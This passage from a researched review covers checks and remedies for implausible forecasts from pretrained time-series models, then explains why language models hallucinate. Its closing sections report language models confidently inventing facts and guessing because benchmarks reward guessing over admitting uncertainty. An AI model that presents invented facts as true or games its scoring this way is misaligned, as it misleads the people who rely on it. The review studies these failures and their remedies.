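False alarms can be an even bigger nuisance. If the months are independent, the chance that a path stays inside all twelve 90% ranges is 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or 28%, so a manager who rejected every path that ever left a range would reject 72% of good paths. If the months always moved together, the manager would reject 10% of them.

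A crude remedy is to widen each month's range until the twelve chances of a miss add up to no more than 10%. Split equally, that allows each range a 0.83% chance of a miss, so each has to cover 99.17%. This works however the months depend on one another, but it makes the ranges wider than necessary when they move together. Chronos-2 also does not output ranges this wide, because its outermost quantiles, 0.01 and 0.99, cover only 98%.

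Models that simulate whole paths offer a better solution. For each path m, a program finds the largest deviation from the centre of all the paths, measured in units of the usual spread at that step:

d<sup>(m)</sup> = max<sub>k</sub> |y<sub>k</sub><sup>(m)</sup> − m<sub>k</sub>| / s<sub>k</sub>

It then sets c to the value that 90% of these deviations don't exceed, and draws a band from m<sub>k</sub> − c s<sub>k</sub> to m<sub>k</sub> + c s<sub>k</sub>. With twelve independent months and normal distributions, c is about 2.6, compared with 1.6 for a single month. If the months' values tend to move together, c is smaller and the band is narrower.

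A band of this kind describes only the spread of the model's own simulated paths, as Perez-Diaz and colleagues stress. If most of those paths climb to 45,000 guests, the band does too. It can therefore flag a path that is unusual for the model, but not an error that most of the paths share.

Fewer models now support such checks. The original Chronos draws complete paths, whereas Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 are faster and more accurate but output only quantiles for each step. Two thirds of the pretrained forecasters that Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed give either single numbers or a separate distribution for each step. Dropping random draws removed one possible source of wild forecasts, but it also left users without sample paths to check. Users can model the dependence between steps themselves with a copula estimated from past data. If they assume the steps are independent, they will usually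 underestimate how long high or low spells last.

### Ranges built from past errors

Conformal methods build ranges from the model's past errors instead of its own uncertainty estimates. In the basic version, split conformal prediction, the user sets aside some data not used to fit the model, has the model forecast them, and records the size of each error. The new range is the forecast plus or minus one of these errors, chosen by its rank in size.

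For example, the manager could have the model forecast the last 39 of the hotel's sixty months, each from the months before it. To get a 90% range, the manager takes the 36th smallest of the 39 errors. If that error is 45 guests and the forecast for February is 450, the range is 405 to 495.

The 39 past errors and the error still to come make 40. If every order of the 40 is equally likely, the new error has a 36 in 40 chance, or 90%, of being among the 36 smallest, which is why the 36th is chosen. This requires no assumption about how the model works or how its errors are distributed, so it applies to a pretrained network as well as to an AR(1), provided the network did not see those 39 months in training. If it did, its past errors are too small and the range is too narrow.

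The guarantee assumes that every order of the errors is equally likely. After the hotels closed in 2020, the new errors were sure to be larger than the old ones, so ranking the old errors could not have prepared the manager for them. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges. Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that a method can reach exactly 95% coverage and still give badly wrong probabilities for extreme events. A manager can't use a conformal range to find out how likely the hotel is to exceed 900 guests.

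Conformal prediction also does not test whether a forecast is plausible. If the model forecasts 45,000 guests for February, the conformal range is 44,955 to 45,045. The range is narrow because the model's earlier forecasts were good, and it makes the absurd forecast look precise. Coverage over many forecasts can still be 90%, because an occasional absurd forecast counts among the 10% of misses that the method allows.

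Conformal methods can also cover whole paths. The program scores each past forecast of a full year by its largest error at any step, adjusted for the usual spread, and ranks the scores. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine past forecasts, but the hotel's five years of records contain at most four separate years to forecast.

A conformal range becomes a useful check if the user builds it around a simple forecast and tests whether the network's forecast falls inside. The hotel's data contains 48 past errors for the seasonal naive rule. Suppose the largest was 55 guests and last February's count was 450. The range for this February is then 395 to 505, which excludes both 45,000 and 890. A range built the same way for August would exclude the flat forecast of 400, which the insanity filter let through. In ordinary times, about one correct forecast in 49 would fall outside the range.

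This is another form of the insanity filter, because the error of the seasonal naive rule is the change from the same month a year earlier. It therefore has the same serious weakness. In late March 2020 it would have rejected a forecast of five guests for April, even though the news had made that forecast reasonable.

### Comparing frequencies

Checks on the size of forecast values can miss a forecast that repeats at the wrong interval. Comparing the spectra of the context and the forecast can reveal this error, because a spectrum shows how strong the cycles of each length are in a series. If a 12-month cycle dominates the context and a 4-month cycle dominates the forecast, the two spectra will differ clearly, even if every forecast value is ordinary.

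The main figure in *Biological Hallucinations in Time-Series Foundation Models*, the study of brain recordings, compares one model's mismatch with another's but doesn't give a threshold for when a mismatch should count as an alarm. The study also compared forecasts with the real signal. A check made in advance would have to compare them with earlier recordings of the same kind instead.

A spectrum check works well on brain recordings because a few seconds contain many cycles. It works badly on monthly data, where a twelve-month forecast contains only one yearly cycle, too little to distinguish a 12-month cycle from a 10-month one. The check also passes forecasts with peaks in the wrong months, and it wrongly flags good point forecasts of noisy series because they are smooth.

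Some warnings may come from a network's hidden states. For example, the signal-strength measure of Zou and colleagues is computed from them and predicts when a forecast will depart from the dynamics of its context. Users of commercial forecasting services can't normally access these states.

### Known relations and physical limits

Forecasts of several variables allow a stricter test, because some combinations of values are impossible. If a model forecasts 500 domestic guests, 200 foreign guests and 900 guests in total, a program can catch the error by adding the first two numbers and comparing the sum with the third. This check takes almost no computation, and false alarms arise only from rounding or from mistakes in the records. However, it misses any error that leaves the total equal to the sum. A forecast of 30,000 domestic guests, 15,000 foreign guests and 45,000 in total passes even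 if all three numbers are far too high.

Physics supplies similar relations. Growers watch the vapour pressure deficit, which measures how much more moisture the air could hold. It follows from the temperature T in degrees Celsius and the relative humidity H:

deficit = 0.6108 × exp(17.27 T / (T + 237.3)) × (1 − H)

At 25 degrees Celsius and 60% relative humidity, the vapor pressure deficit is about 1.27 kilopascals. If a model forecasts this temperature and humidity together with a deficit of 2.5 kilopascals, at least one of the three numbers must be wrong, even though each would be unremarkable on a warm day.

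Limits on single variables work the same way. A hotel can't have a negative number of guests, and humidity can't exceed 100%. Economic limits are less certain than physical ones. Many economists once assumed interest rates could not fall below zero, and a check based on that assumption would have rejected correct forecasts of the European Central Bank's deposit rate from 2014 to 2022.

### Learning relations from data

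In many systems the variables are clearly related, but nobody can write down the formula. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation with Diffusion in Multi-Variate Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wichitwechkarn, Fox and Choudhary, 2025) proposes learning the relation from data. It studies networks that fill in missing values. Forecasting is the special case where all the missing values lie in the future. The known values are the prompt, and the values the network fills in are the response.

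Hallucinations can be defined as distributional or relational. In a distributional hallucination, the prompt and response together lie outside the distribution of a chosen dataset. In a relational hallucination, the two together break a relation that holds in that dataset. If the relation is f(x) = 0, where x is the prompt and response together, the relational error is |f(x)|, and a response counts as a relational hallucination when this error exceeds a threshold.

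Their example has three variables with x<sub>0</sub> + x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> = 0. In the training data, x<sub>0</sub> and x<sub>1</sub> lie between 0 and 10, and x<sub>2</sub> lies between 0 and 20. If the prompt is 21 and 22 and the response is 43, the sum is right but the numbers are far outside their training ranges, so this is only a distributional hallucination. If the prompt is 1 and 2 and the response is 7, every number is within its training range but the sum is off by 4. This is both a relational hallucination and a distributional one, because no such combination occurs in the training data.

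A relational hallucination is the same thing as the broken-relation forecast in the hotel example. A distributional hallucination is a poorer guide to implausible forecasts, because the context alone can trigger it. If the hotel's context includes a month with five guests, every possible forecast counts as a hallucination, including the best one. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues acknowledge this and concentrate on relations.

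Each dataset has its own detector, a diffusion model, which is a network that learns to remove random noise from data. To check a response, a program adds a little noise to the prompt and response together, and the diffusion model removes noise in a single step. The combined-error score is the root mean squared difference between the original numbers and the cleaned ones.

A perfect denoiser would move the combination (1, 2, 7) to the nearest one that satisfies the sum, about (2.33, 3.33, 5.67). Each number changes by 1.33, so the score is 1.33. The combination (21, 22, 43) already satisfies the sum, so the denoiser would leave it unchanged and the score would be zero. A real denoiser is less exact, but in a small test with two variables the score stayed low where the relation held, even in regions without training data. Several other scores the researchers tried, based on how the values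 move during the whole denoising process, did not respond to relational error.

Wichitwechkarn and colleagues needed known relations between variables to measure how well the detector worked, so they took two variables from each of five public datasets and computed a third from them.

| Dataset | First two variables | Third variable |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Consumption of two customers | Their difference |
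| Weather | Temperature and humidity | Vapour pressure deficit |
| Traffic | Two traffic series | Their sum |
| Illness | Two illness series | Their difference |
| Transformer | Electrical load and oil temperature | Their product |

The experiment tested two pretrained networks, MOMENT and Timer, on three tasks with windows of 24 steps. In the first task, the network received the two original variables and filled in the third. In the second task, it received the third variable and filled in the two original ones. In the third task, it received the first 12 steps of all three variables and forecast the remaining 12.

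The headline result is that pretrained networks "relationally hallucinate" up to 59.5% as much as a weak baseline, which fills every gap with the variable's average in the training data. Timer's relational error, averaged over all tasks and datasets, was 59.5% of the baseline's, so the figure is not the share of responses that were hallucinations. MOMENT's error was about 45% of the baseline's, and the diffusion models' error was 15.3%. The diffusion models had trained on these datasets.

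Most of the 59.5% comes from the two gap-filling tasks, where Timer averaged about 75%. MOMENT was at a disadvantage on those tasks because it processes each variable separately and can't use two of them to work out the third. In forecasting, the averages were only 28% for Timer and 18% for MOMENT.

Even those lower figures are hard to interpret, because the study uses the same baseline error for all three tasks. In forecasting, the baseline predicts only averages, so it should have no relational error when the relation is a sum. If one variable is always the sum of two others, its average is also the sum of their averages. Comparing the pretrained networks with the diffusion models, which are small networks trained on the data, avoids this problem. In forecasting, the two pretrained networks had between 2.4 and 16 times the diffusion models' relational error, depending on the dataset.

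The detector separated good responses from bad ones well. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues labelled a response "low" if its score was below the training-data median and "high" if it was in the top quarter, and compared the true relational errors of the two groups. On four datasets, the two groups' error distributions overlapped by less than 0.1% for both MOMENT and Timer. On the transformer data, they overlapped by 8.8% for MOMENT and 3.7% for Timer. The comparison leaves out the responses in between, which are the hardest to classify.

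The labels are also relative, because a quarter of the training responses count as "high" however good the network is. If a network's worst quarter contained only trivial errors, a user who rejected everything labelled "high" would throw away many sound forecasts. The user would have to base a threshold on how much error the decision can tolerate, and the score doesn't directly measure that.

Training the detector took between 2 and 22 hours on a single modest graphics card. Training also requires plenty of data from the user's own system, which removes part of the appeal of a zero-shot forecaster. The researchers say their simple design would not scale well to many variables or long windows.

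Researchers can also use the same score to choose among several responses. MOMENT and Timer always give the same answer to the same prompt, so the researchers generated different responses by randomly switching off parts of each network (dropout), then kept the one with the lowest score. They report that this reduced relational error by up to 47.7% compared with the network's ordinary response. That was the best of thirty results, for Timer's forecasts on the traffic data. The average reduction was about 25%, and the smallest, for MOMENT's forecasts on the illness data, was under 4%. The researchers measured only whether the chosen responses respected the relation, and a forecast that does so can still be far from the outcome.

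## What makes such forecasts rarer?

The checks described so far reject a bad forecast after the model has made it. Other remedies aim to prevent bad forecasts, and their value depends on whether they reduce the worst errors or only the average error. Zou and colleagues strengthened the context signal inside a network specifically to reduce strange forecasts, but most studies of remedies report only average errors.

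### Further training

Carriero and colleagues write that patently unreasonable forecasts call for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned TimesFM and the large first-generation Moirai on their US economic data. A network with hundreds of millions of parameters can easily overfit such a small dataset, learning chance patterns instead of lasting ones. They therefore froze most layers, which left about 10 million adjustable parameters out of 200 million in TimesFM and 311 million in Moirai. They repeated the training for each year of the test, which took about ten hours per model on a graphics processor, far longer than fitting a BVAR on an ordinary computer.

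The fine-tuned models were about as accurate as the originals or slightly better. When the economists retrained all of Moirai, as its developers recommended, it overfitted severely and forecast new data poorly. They published the typical spread of the fine-tuned models' error ratios but not the highest ratios, so readers can't tell whether fine-tuning fixed the implausible forecasts that led them to try it.

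Evidence from finance on fine-tuning is mixed. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, cites one study in which TimesFM needed fine-tuning to compete with a standard volatility model, and another in which fine-tuning brought only limited gains in forecasting stock returns. More training data may help. BISTRO, the BIS's further-trained version of Moirai, was typically more accurate than the original but still had very high error ratios for a few countries. Developers can also pretrain a model for a single field, as with *MACROCAST* (2026) for real-time macroeconomic forecasting.

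Switching to a newer model improved Moirai more than fine-tuning did. In the test by Carriero and colleagues, the worst one-month error ratio among the 120 series was 1.436 for the old Moirai and 1.068 for Moirai 2.0. The median ratio fell from 0.961 for the original Chronos to 0.945 for Chronos-2, but the worst ratio rose from 1.086 to 1.101.

The test period ended in 2019, so the newer models may have trained on some of the data they were tested on, which can help a great deal. When the economists estimated the BVAR and the factor model on data up to 2022, including the test period, and repeated the test, both clearly outperformed the pretrained models.

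### Forecasting a simple model's errors

Carriero and colleagues had more success with a hybrid, in which a BVAR makes the forecast and a pretrained model corrects it. They first fit the BVAR and compute its past errors, e<sub>t</sub> = y<sub>t</sub> − ŷ<sub>t</sub><sup>BVAR</sup>. The pretrained model receives these errors as its context and forecasts how they will continue. The final forecast is the sum:

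ŷ<sub>T+h</sub> = ŷ<sub>T+h</sub><sup>BVAR</sup> + ê<sub>T+h</sub>

If the BVAR forecasts 450 hotel guests and the pretrained model predicts that forecast will be 10 too low, the hybrid forecasts 460. The table shows the median and worst error ratios relative to the AR(1) across the 120 series.

| Model | Median, 1 month | Worst, 1 month | Median, 12 months | Worst, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
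| BVAR | 0.983 | 1.158 | 0.999 | 1.162 |
| Moirai (old, large) | 0.999 | 1.436 | 1.001 | 1.324 |
| BVAR with Moirai | 0.973 | 1.139 | 0.998 | 1.164 |
| TimesFM | 1.014 | 1.482 | 1.001 | 1.440 |
| BVAR with TimesFM | 0.980 | 1.150 | 0.999 | 1.174 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.968 | 1.068 | 0.995 | 1.189 |

The hybrid lowers the worst ratios to about the BVAR's own level, so it is one of the few remedies with evidence on bad cases. But each ratio covers 420 months. A model with a ratio of 1.139 could match the AR(1)'s usual error in 419 months and still miss by about 11 times as much in the remaining month. With a ratio of 1.436, it could miss by 21 times as much. The economists also did not report a hybrid with Lag-Llama, whose worst ratio of 7.3 would have been a much harder test.

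The hybrid also makes some of the best forecasts less accurate. TimesFM's ratio for new housing construction twelve months ahead was 0.48, while the best ratio of its hybrid on any series was 0.677. This contradicts the claim by Carriero and colleagues that the hybrid lowers the errors for all series. The loss of accuracy may be smaller than it looks, because TimesFM's training data included the housing collapse of 2007–09.

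A stable base, such as a simple model's forecast, makes the pretrained model's mistakes smaller because it only has to forecast the simple model's errors, which vary less than the original data. The hotel's counts have a standard deviation of about 180 guests. Suppose the simple model's errors have a standard deviation of 20. If the pretrained model's output is off by two standard deviations, the final forecast is off by 360 guests when it forecasts the counts, but only by 40 when it forecasts the errors. A good simple model's errors also vary around zero, so if the pretrained model drifts back to the average of its context, it adds almost nothing to the forecast.

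This protection has limits. The network can still output 100 scaled units, which would add 2,000 guests. One extreme month, such as April 2020, makes the errors in the context larger, which increases the scale. And if the base model forecasts badly, as BVARs did in the spring of 2020, the hybrid builds on that bad forecast.

The improvement over the BVAR is largest one month ahead. Carriero and colleagues attribute this to the models' different strengths. Across the 120 series, the correlation between the BVAR's error ratios and TimesFM's is only 0.07 at one month but 0.59 at six, so at short horizons TimesFM often does well on series that the BVAR forecasts poorly. But these correlations compare average accuracy by series, and the value of a correction depends on the errors in individual months. Another possible reason is that a good model's errors have little pattern that lasts a year.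 The correction would then shrink towards zero at long horizons and leave the BVAR's forecast almost unchanged, which fits the twelve-month results.

### Supplying trends and common movements

Jing, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting with Factor-Augmented Time Series Foundation Models*, tested a similar hybrid at Amazon and compared it with a second design. They first fit a dynamic factor model, which splits each series into components called factors. These include a trend, yearly and weekly cycles, the effects of special events, and movements shared with broader series, as when sales of one product follow total sales. In the second design, the pretrained model forecasts the series itself and receives the factors as additional inputs that extend into the future.

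The data were 155 daily supply-chain series. The researchers had carefully tuned the factor model for four of them, which were broad totals, but not for the other 151, which were more detailed. The table shows the root mean squared errors for forecasts up to 128 days ahead.

| Method | Broad series | Detailed series |
|---|---|---|
| Factor model alone | 0.0715 | 0.4736 |
| Chronos-2 alone | 0.1271 | 0.2689 |
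| Chronos-2 with event dates | 0.0877 | 0.2571 |
| Chronos-2 with factors | 0.0703 | 0.2514 |
| Chronos-2 forecasting the factor model's errors | 0.0705 | 0.3463 |

On the broad series, both designs cut Chronos-2's error by about 45%. Event dates alone achieved more than two thirds of that reduction, so knowing when special events would occur provided much of the benefit. Both designs were only slightly better than the factor model alone.

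On the detailed series, forecasting the factor model's errors gave a root mean squared error 29% higher than Chronos-2's own, but the mean absolute percentage error fell slightly, from 1.55% to 1.54%. This suggests that the hybrid improved many ordinary forecasts and made some bad ones worse. Jing and colleagues inspected individual series and traced the problem to faults in the factor model's forecasts. Supplying the factors as inputs was safer, because the network could give unhelpful ones little weight.

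This design requires a network that uses additional inputs well. Three of the four pretrained models benefited, but the old Moirai became less accurate, with its error on the broad series rising from 0.168 to 0.181. Chronos-2 may have done well partly because the factors line up in time with the series; it failed to use delayed relationships in the tests by Ghoroghchian and colleagues.

A company does not need a well-tuned factor model for every product. For the 139 most detailed series, factors from the single broadest series reduced Chronos-2's error from 0.279 to 0.263, almost as much as factors from all levels did.

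Jing and colleagues report averages over many series, start dates and horizons, but no worst cases. They also don't yet have a valid way to build a range for the hybrid, because the factor model's forecasts and its errors are generally not independent. So a user of the hybrid would lose the warning that an unusually wide range can give.

### Combining several forecasts

If two models forecast inflation of 2.1% and 2.3% and a third forecasts 40%, the mean is 14.8% and the median is 2.3%. Giving the third model a weight of 10% and splitting the rest equally still produces a forecast of about 6%. The median stays at 2.3% however high the third forecast is, but this requires at least three models, because the median of two forecasts is their mean.

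The median also fails if most of the models err in the same direction. Pretrained models tend to do badly on the same series. In the test by Carriero and colleagues, the error ratios of Moirai and Chronos for forecasts one month ahead had a correlation of 0.80. The median of a pretrained model, a BVAR and a seasonal naive rule is therefore likely to guard against implausible forecasts better than the median of three pretrained models.

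Taking medians can create a new problem when several variables have to add up. Suppose three models forecast the hotel's guests as follows.

| Forecast | Domestic | Foreign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Model B | 450 | 300 | 750 |
| Model C | 600 | 150 | 750 |
| Median | 500 | 200 | 750 |

Each model's parts add up to its total, but the medians across the three models do not, so combining three sound forecasts has produced one whose parts don't match its total. The manager can avoid this by taking the median of each part and adding those medians to get the total. Using means instead of medians also avoids the problem, because the means of the parts always add up to the mean of the totals.

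In ordinary conditions, the mean has an advantage because it uses every forecast. If two models have equally large errors with correlation ρ, the mean squared error of their average is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of either model. Averaging therefore halves the mean squared error if the errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 10% if ρ is 0.8. *Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters* (2026) reports that whether the mean or the median performs better depends on the data. The median is more attractive when some models are unstable, and *Forecast-Then-Optimize Deep Learning Methods* (2025) cites its use in COVID-19 forecasting as an example.

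Brini's results are good evidence for averaging a pretrained model with a statistical one. He compared nine pretrained models with eight econometric ones on the volatility of 50 stocks, currencies and futures. The econometric benchmark, Log-HAR, predicts volatility from its recent daily, weekly and monthly levels. Only Tiny Time Mixers beat it at every horizon, by a narrow margin. A simple average of the two models' forecasts matched the best single model, and a statistical test could not rule it out as the best for at least 98% of the assets.

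These results concern average losses, so they do not establish that combining models prevents absurd forecasts. Averaging two models' forecasts only halves an extreme error from one of them. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) tries unequal weights, such as 25% for Lag-Llama and 75% for AutoGluon, an automatic forecasting tool. With those weights, a quarter of any extreme error from Lag-Llama would remain in the combined forecast.

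### Weighting models by recent errors

A program can also adjust the weights as outcomes arrive. Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, combine a pretrained model with a linear model that a program keeps refitting to new data. The weight on the pretrained model is

w = exp(−ηL<sub>1</sub>) / (exp(−ηL<sub>1</sub>) + exp(−ηL<sub>2</sub>))

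Here L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>2</sub> are the total past losses of the pretrained and linear models, and η controls how fast the weight responds to losses. With η = 0.5 and losses of 3 and 5, the pretrained model gets 73% of the weight. If a terrible forecast then adds 20 to its loss, its weight drops to about 0.01%.

A weight based on total losses reacts slowly to gradual changes, so Lee and colleagues compute a second weight from recent losses only and blend the two. This method improved accuracy in all their experiments, whereas a plain average did poorly. Brini's plain average probably did well because his two models were about equally accurate.

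The weights change only after an outcome is known, so they can't prevent the first absurd forecast. With a weight of 73% on a forecast of 45,000 guests and 27% on one of 450, the combined forecast is about 33,000. If the forecast is for twelve months ahead, the program can't measure the error until a year later.

The method's mathematical guarantee offers little protection against rare, disastrous forecasts. With a suitable η, the combination's total loss over T forecasts exceeds that of the better model by at most L<sub>max</sub>√(T ln 2 / 2), where L<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible loss on one forecast. For 100 forecasts, this limit is about 5.9 times L<sub>max</sub>. If a model can forecast any number, L<sub>max</sub> has no upper limit unless the program clips the forecasts.

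Recent errors are more useful for judging a model when its failures last. Carriero and colleagues found that TimesFM's twelve-month forecasts of some gaps between interest rates were inaccurate for long periods in the late 1980s and again from 2017 to 2019. A program that tracked these errors could have given TimesFM less weight during those periods, though only after a delay.

Other methods discard some forecasts instead of only reweighting them all, and discarding is the important step for a user worried about absurd forecasts. *Synapse* (2025) chooses and weights a subset of pretrained models at each time step, and reports its largest gains at long horizons, where fixed combinations did badly. *From Many Models, One* (2025), which combines macroeconomic forecasts, supports an earlier finding that much of the gain can come from discarding some forecasts and averaging the rest.

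### When a simple model should take over

The program should compute a simple model's forecast alongside every network forecast, so that a replacement is ready when needed. The seasonal naive rule and an AR(1) that returns to its average are good choices because they stay in range. A combination of classical models may be more accurate. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (2025) averages four of them, including ARIMA and Theta, but a median would be safer in case one of the four fails.

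For series such as interest and exchange rates, the simple model should be the default until a pretrained model has done better on new data. Among the groups of US series that Carriero and colleagues tested, these rates were the only one on which most models typically did worse than the AR(1) at every horizon, though the original Chronos roughly matched it.

In other cases, the simple model's forecast should replace any individual forecast that falls outside the allowed range or breaks a known relation, unless news explains it. If the network can produce several candidates, the user can try the one with the lowest combined-error score before using the simple model.

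If the network's errors on a series are repeatedly larger than the simple model's, the simple model should be used for the whole series. The user needs to record both models' errors at each horizon, and how often outcomes fall inside the network's ranges. One possible rule is to switch if the network has had the larger error in at least ten of the last twelve months. If the two models were equally good and the months independent, this would happen by chance in about 2% of twelve-month periods. The rule doesn't account for the size of the errors, so the user also needs to track the largest error.

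False alarms usually do little harm. Suppose the network normally misses by 18 guests and the simple model by 22, but one network forecast in 200 misses by 5,000. The table shows the average miss under three policies. The check in the last row catches the absurd forecast but also rejects four good ones.

| Policy | Average miss |
|---|---|
| Always use the network | 42.9 |
| Always use the simple model | 22.0 |
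| Use the network, but switch when a check fails | 18.1 |

Each false alarm adds only 4 guests to the forecast error, while catching an absurd forecast reduces the error by almost 5,000. False alarms do more harm when the simple model is badly wrong. In April 2020, replacing an informed forecast of five guests with the usual 600 would have added 595 to the error, so a person who knows the news should be able to overrule the switch.

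## What does hallucination mean in language models, and what causes it?

Time-series researchers took the word "hallucination" from work on language, where it has more than one meaning. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, quote a dictionary that defines it as "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm". Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, add that the model presents its incorrect "facts" with high confidence. These errors are harmful because they are plausible. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented court cases that they believed were real.

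### Unfaithful and unfactual output

Output is unfaithful if it contradicts or departs from the input, and unfactual if it is false about the world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give examples of both in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. Those answers are unfaithful because the word in the prompt has only one D. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, and all three were wrong. Those titles are only unfactual, because nothing in the question contradicts them.

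Output can be unfaithful to its source and still be factual, and vice versa. Suppose a hotel opened in 1958, but its brochure gives the year as 1985. A summary of the brochure that repeats 1985 is faithful but not factual. If the model instead gives 1958, which it got from elsewhere, the summary is factual but unfaithful to the brochure.

In machine translation and speech recognition, "hallucination" usually means output that is unrelated to its source. A translation program hallucinates if it turns a German complaint about a cold shower into a fluent English sentence about football, and so does a speech recognizer that fills a pause with a sentence nobody spoke. Kalai and Vempala call these closed-domain hallucinations, as opposed to open-domain ones, which have no basis in the training data. They see no clear statistical reason why closed-domain errors must occur, because a program that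 can check the output against the source can also filter out the mistakes.

These differences make hallucination hard to measure. According to *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, no widely accepted metric or dataset captures all its aspects.

### From writing text to judging it

The leading statistical explanation starts with the base model, the network after it has learned to predict text but before developers train it to be a helpful assistant. A base model assigns a probability to every possible text. Kalai and colleagues generously assume that its training text contains no errors. The model could then avoid errors by only repeating that text, or by always answering "I don't know", but either would make it a poor model of language.

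To find out which errors a good model must make, they compare writing text with an easier task, which is judging whether a given text is valid. Half the texts in this imagined test are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can take the test. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The result is

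err ≥ 2 × err<sub>judge</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of errors in the text the model writes, err<sub>judge</sub> is the model's error rate on the test, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total probability of those texts in the training distribution.

To prove this, first suppose the model wrongly accepts k errors. It gives each a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes one of them more than k/|E| of the time. Now suppose it wrongly rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training distribution. If δ is zero, the model also gives 30% of its probability to the texts it rejects. The valid texts among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest of the 30% must be on errors. Adding the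 two lower bounds on the probability of errors gives the formula.

For example, suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text. There is one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. It is right to reject the wrong dates, but the correct date makes up half the test, so err<sub>judge</sub> is 50%. The model accepts no dates, so δ is zero. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the actual rate, 364/365, is almost the same.

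### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala calculate how often a model faces an arbitrary fact it has never seen. Arbitrary facts are those that no rule or pattern can predict, such as birthdays or what a stranger had for lunch. The calculation uses an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, eight for each of 100 well-known people and one for each of 200 others. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 don't mention that person. By the same reasoning, about 20% of new statements will concern people who don't appear in the training text. The model could have memorized the 200 birthdays that appear only once, so it won't necessarily get them wrong. We use them only to estimate how many new statements will concern people missing from the training text.

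A calibrated base model completes sentences about birthdays much as its training text does. If that text always gives a date, the model will too, even for people whose birthdays it hasn't learned. Suppose these are 20% of the people it is tested on. The model will give the right date for about 1 in 365 of them, so its overall error rate will be 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%, assuming it is right about everyone else.

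Kalai and colleagues prove a general version that includes questions and "I don't know" answers. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. In the birthday example the rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, even though two thirds of the people appear only once.

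The usual summary, "20% seen once means at least 20% errors", understates how much the other terms matter. The table shows the guaranteed minimum error rate for birthdays when sr is 20% and δ is zero.

| Training examples | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

With only 1,000 examples, the formula gives a negative minimum, which guarantees nothing. For very large N, the minimum could not be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is barely above it.

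The floor depends on the model being calibrated, and pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, and δ equals the slope of that loss when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If the slope isn't zero, a small rescaling would reduce the loss, so training should push δ towards zero. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after further training.

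This explains why models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong but often invent a birthday for someone obscure. It doesn't explain every hallucination. Kalai and Vempala point out that most published articles appear many times in training text, so statistics alone don't force a model to invent references. They suggest limited capacity as a possible cause. The miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" have a different cause. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Models can also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

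### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train models to be more truthful, but the models still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns it 0.1 points on average, which is better than the zero it gets for "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

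One proposed remedy is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and not answering scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A guess with a chance p of being right then has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points, which is positive only if p is above 0.75.

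Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how scoring affects whether a simple safeguard looks worthwhile. They gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. The safeguard had each model answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

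Kalai and colleagues report that when the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. With no penalty, the rule was never to decline, so the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead. Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, even though the questions stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by declining every question.

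The experiment shows that ordinary scoring makes a useful safeguard look bad. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from developers trying to raise such scores. Measuring that would require training similar models under different scoring rules.

### Objections to the statistical account

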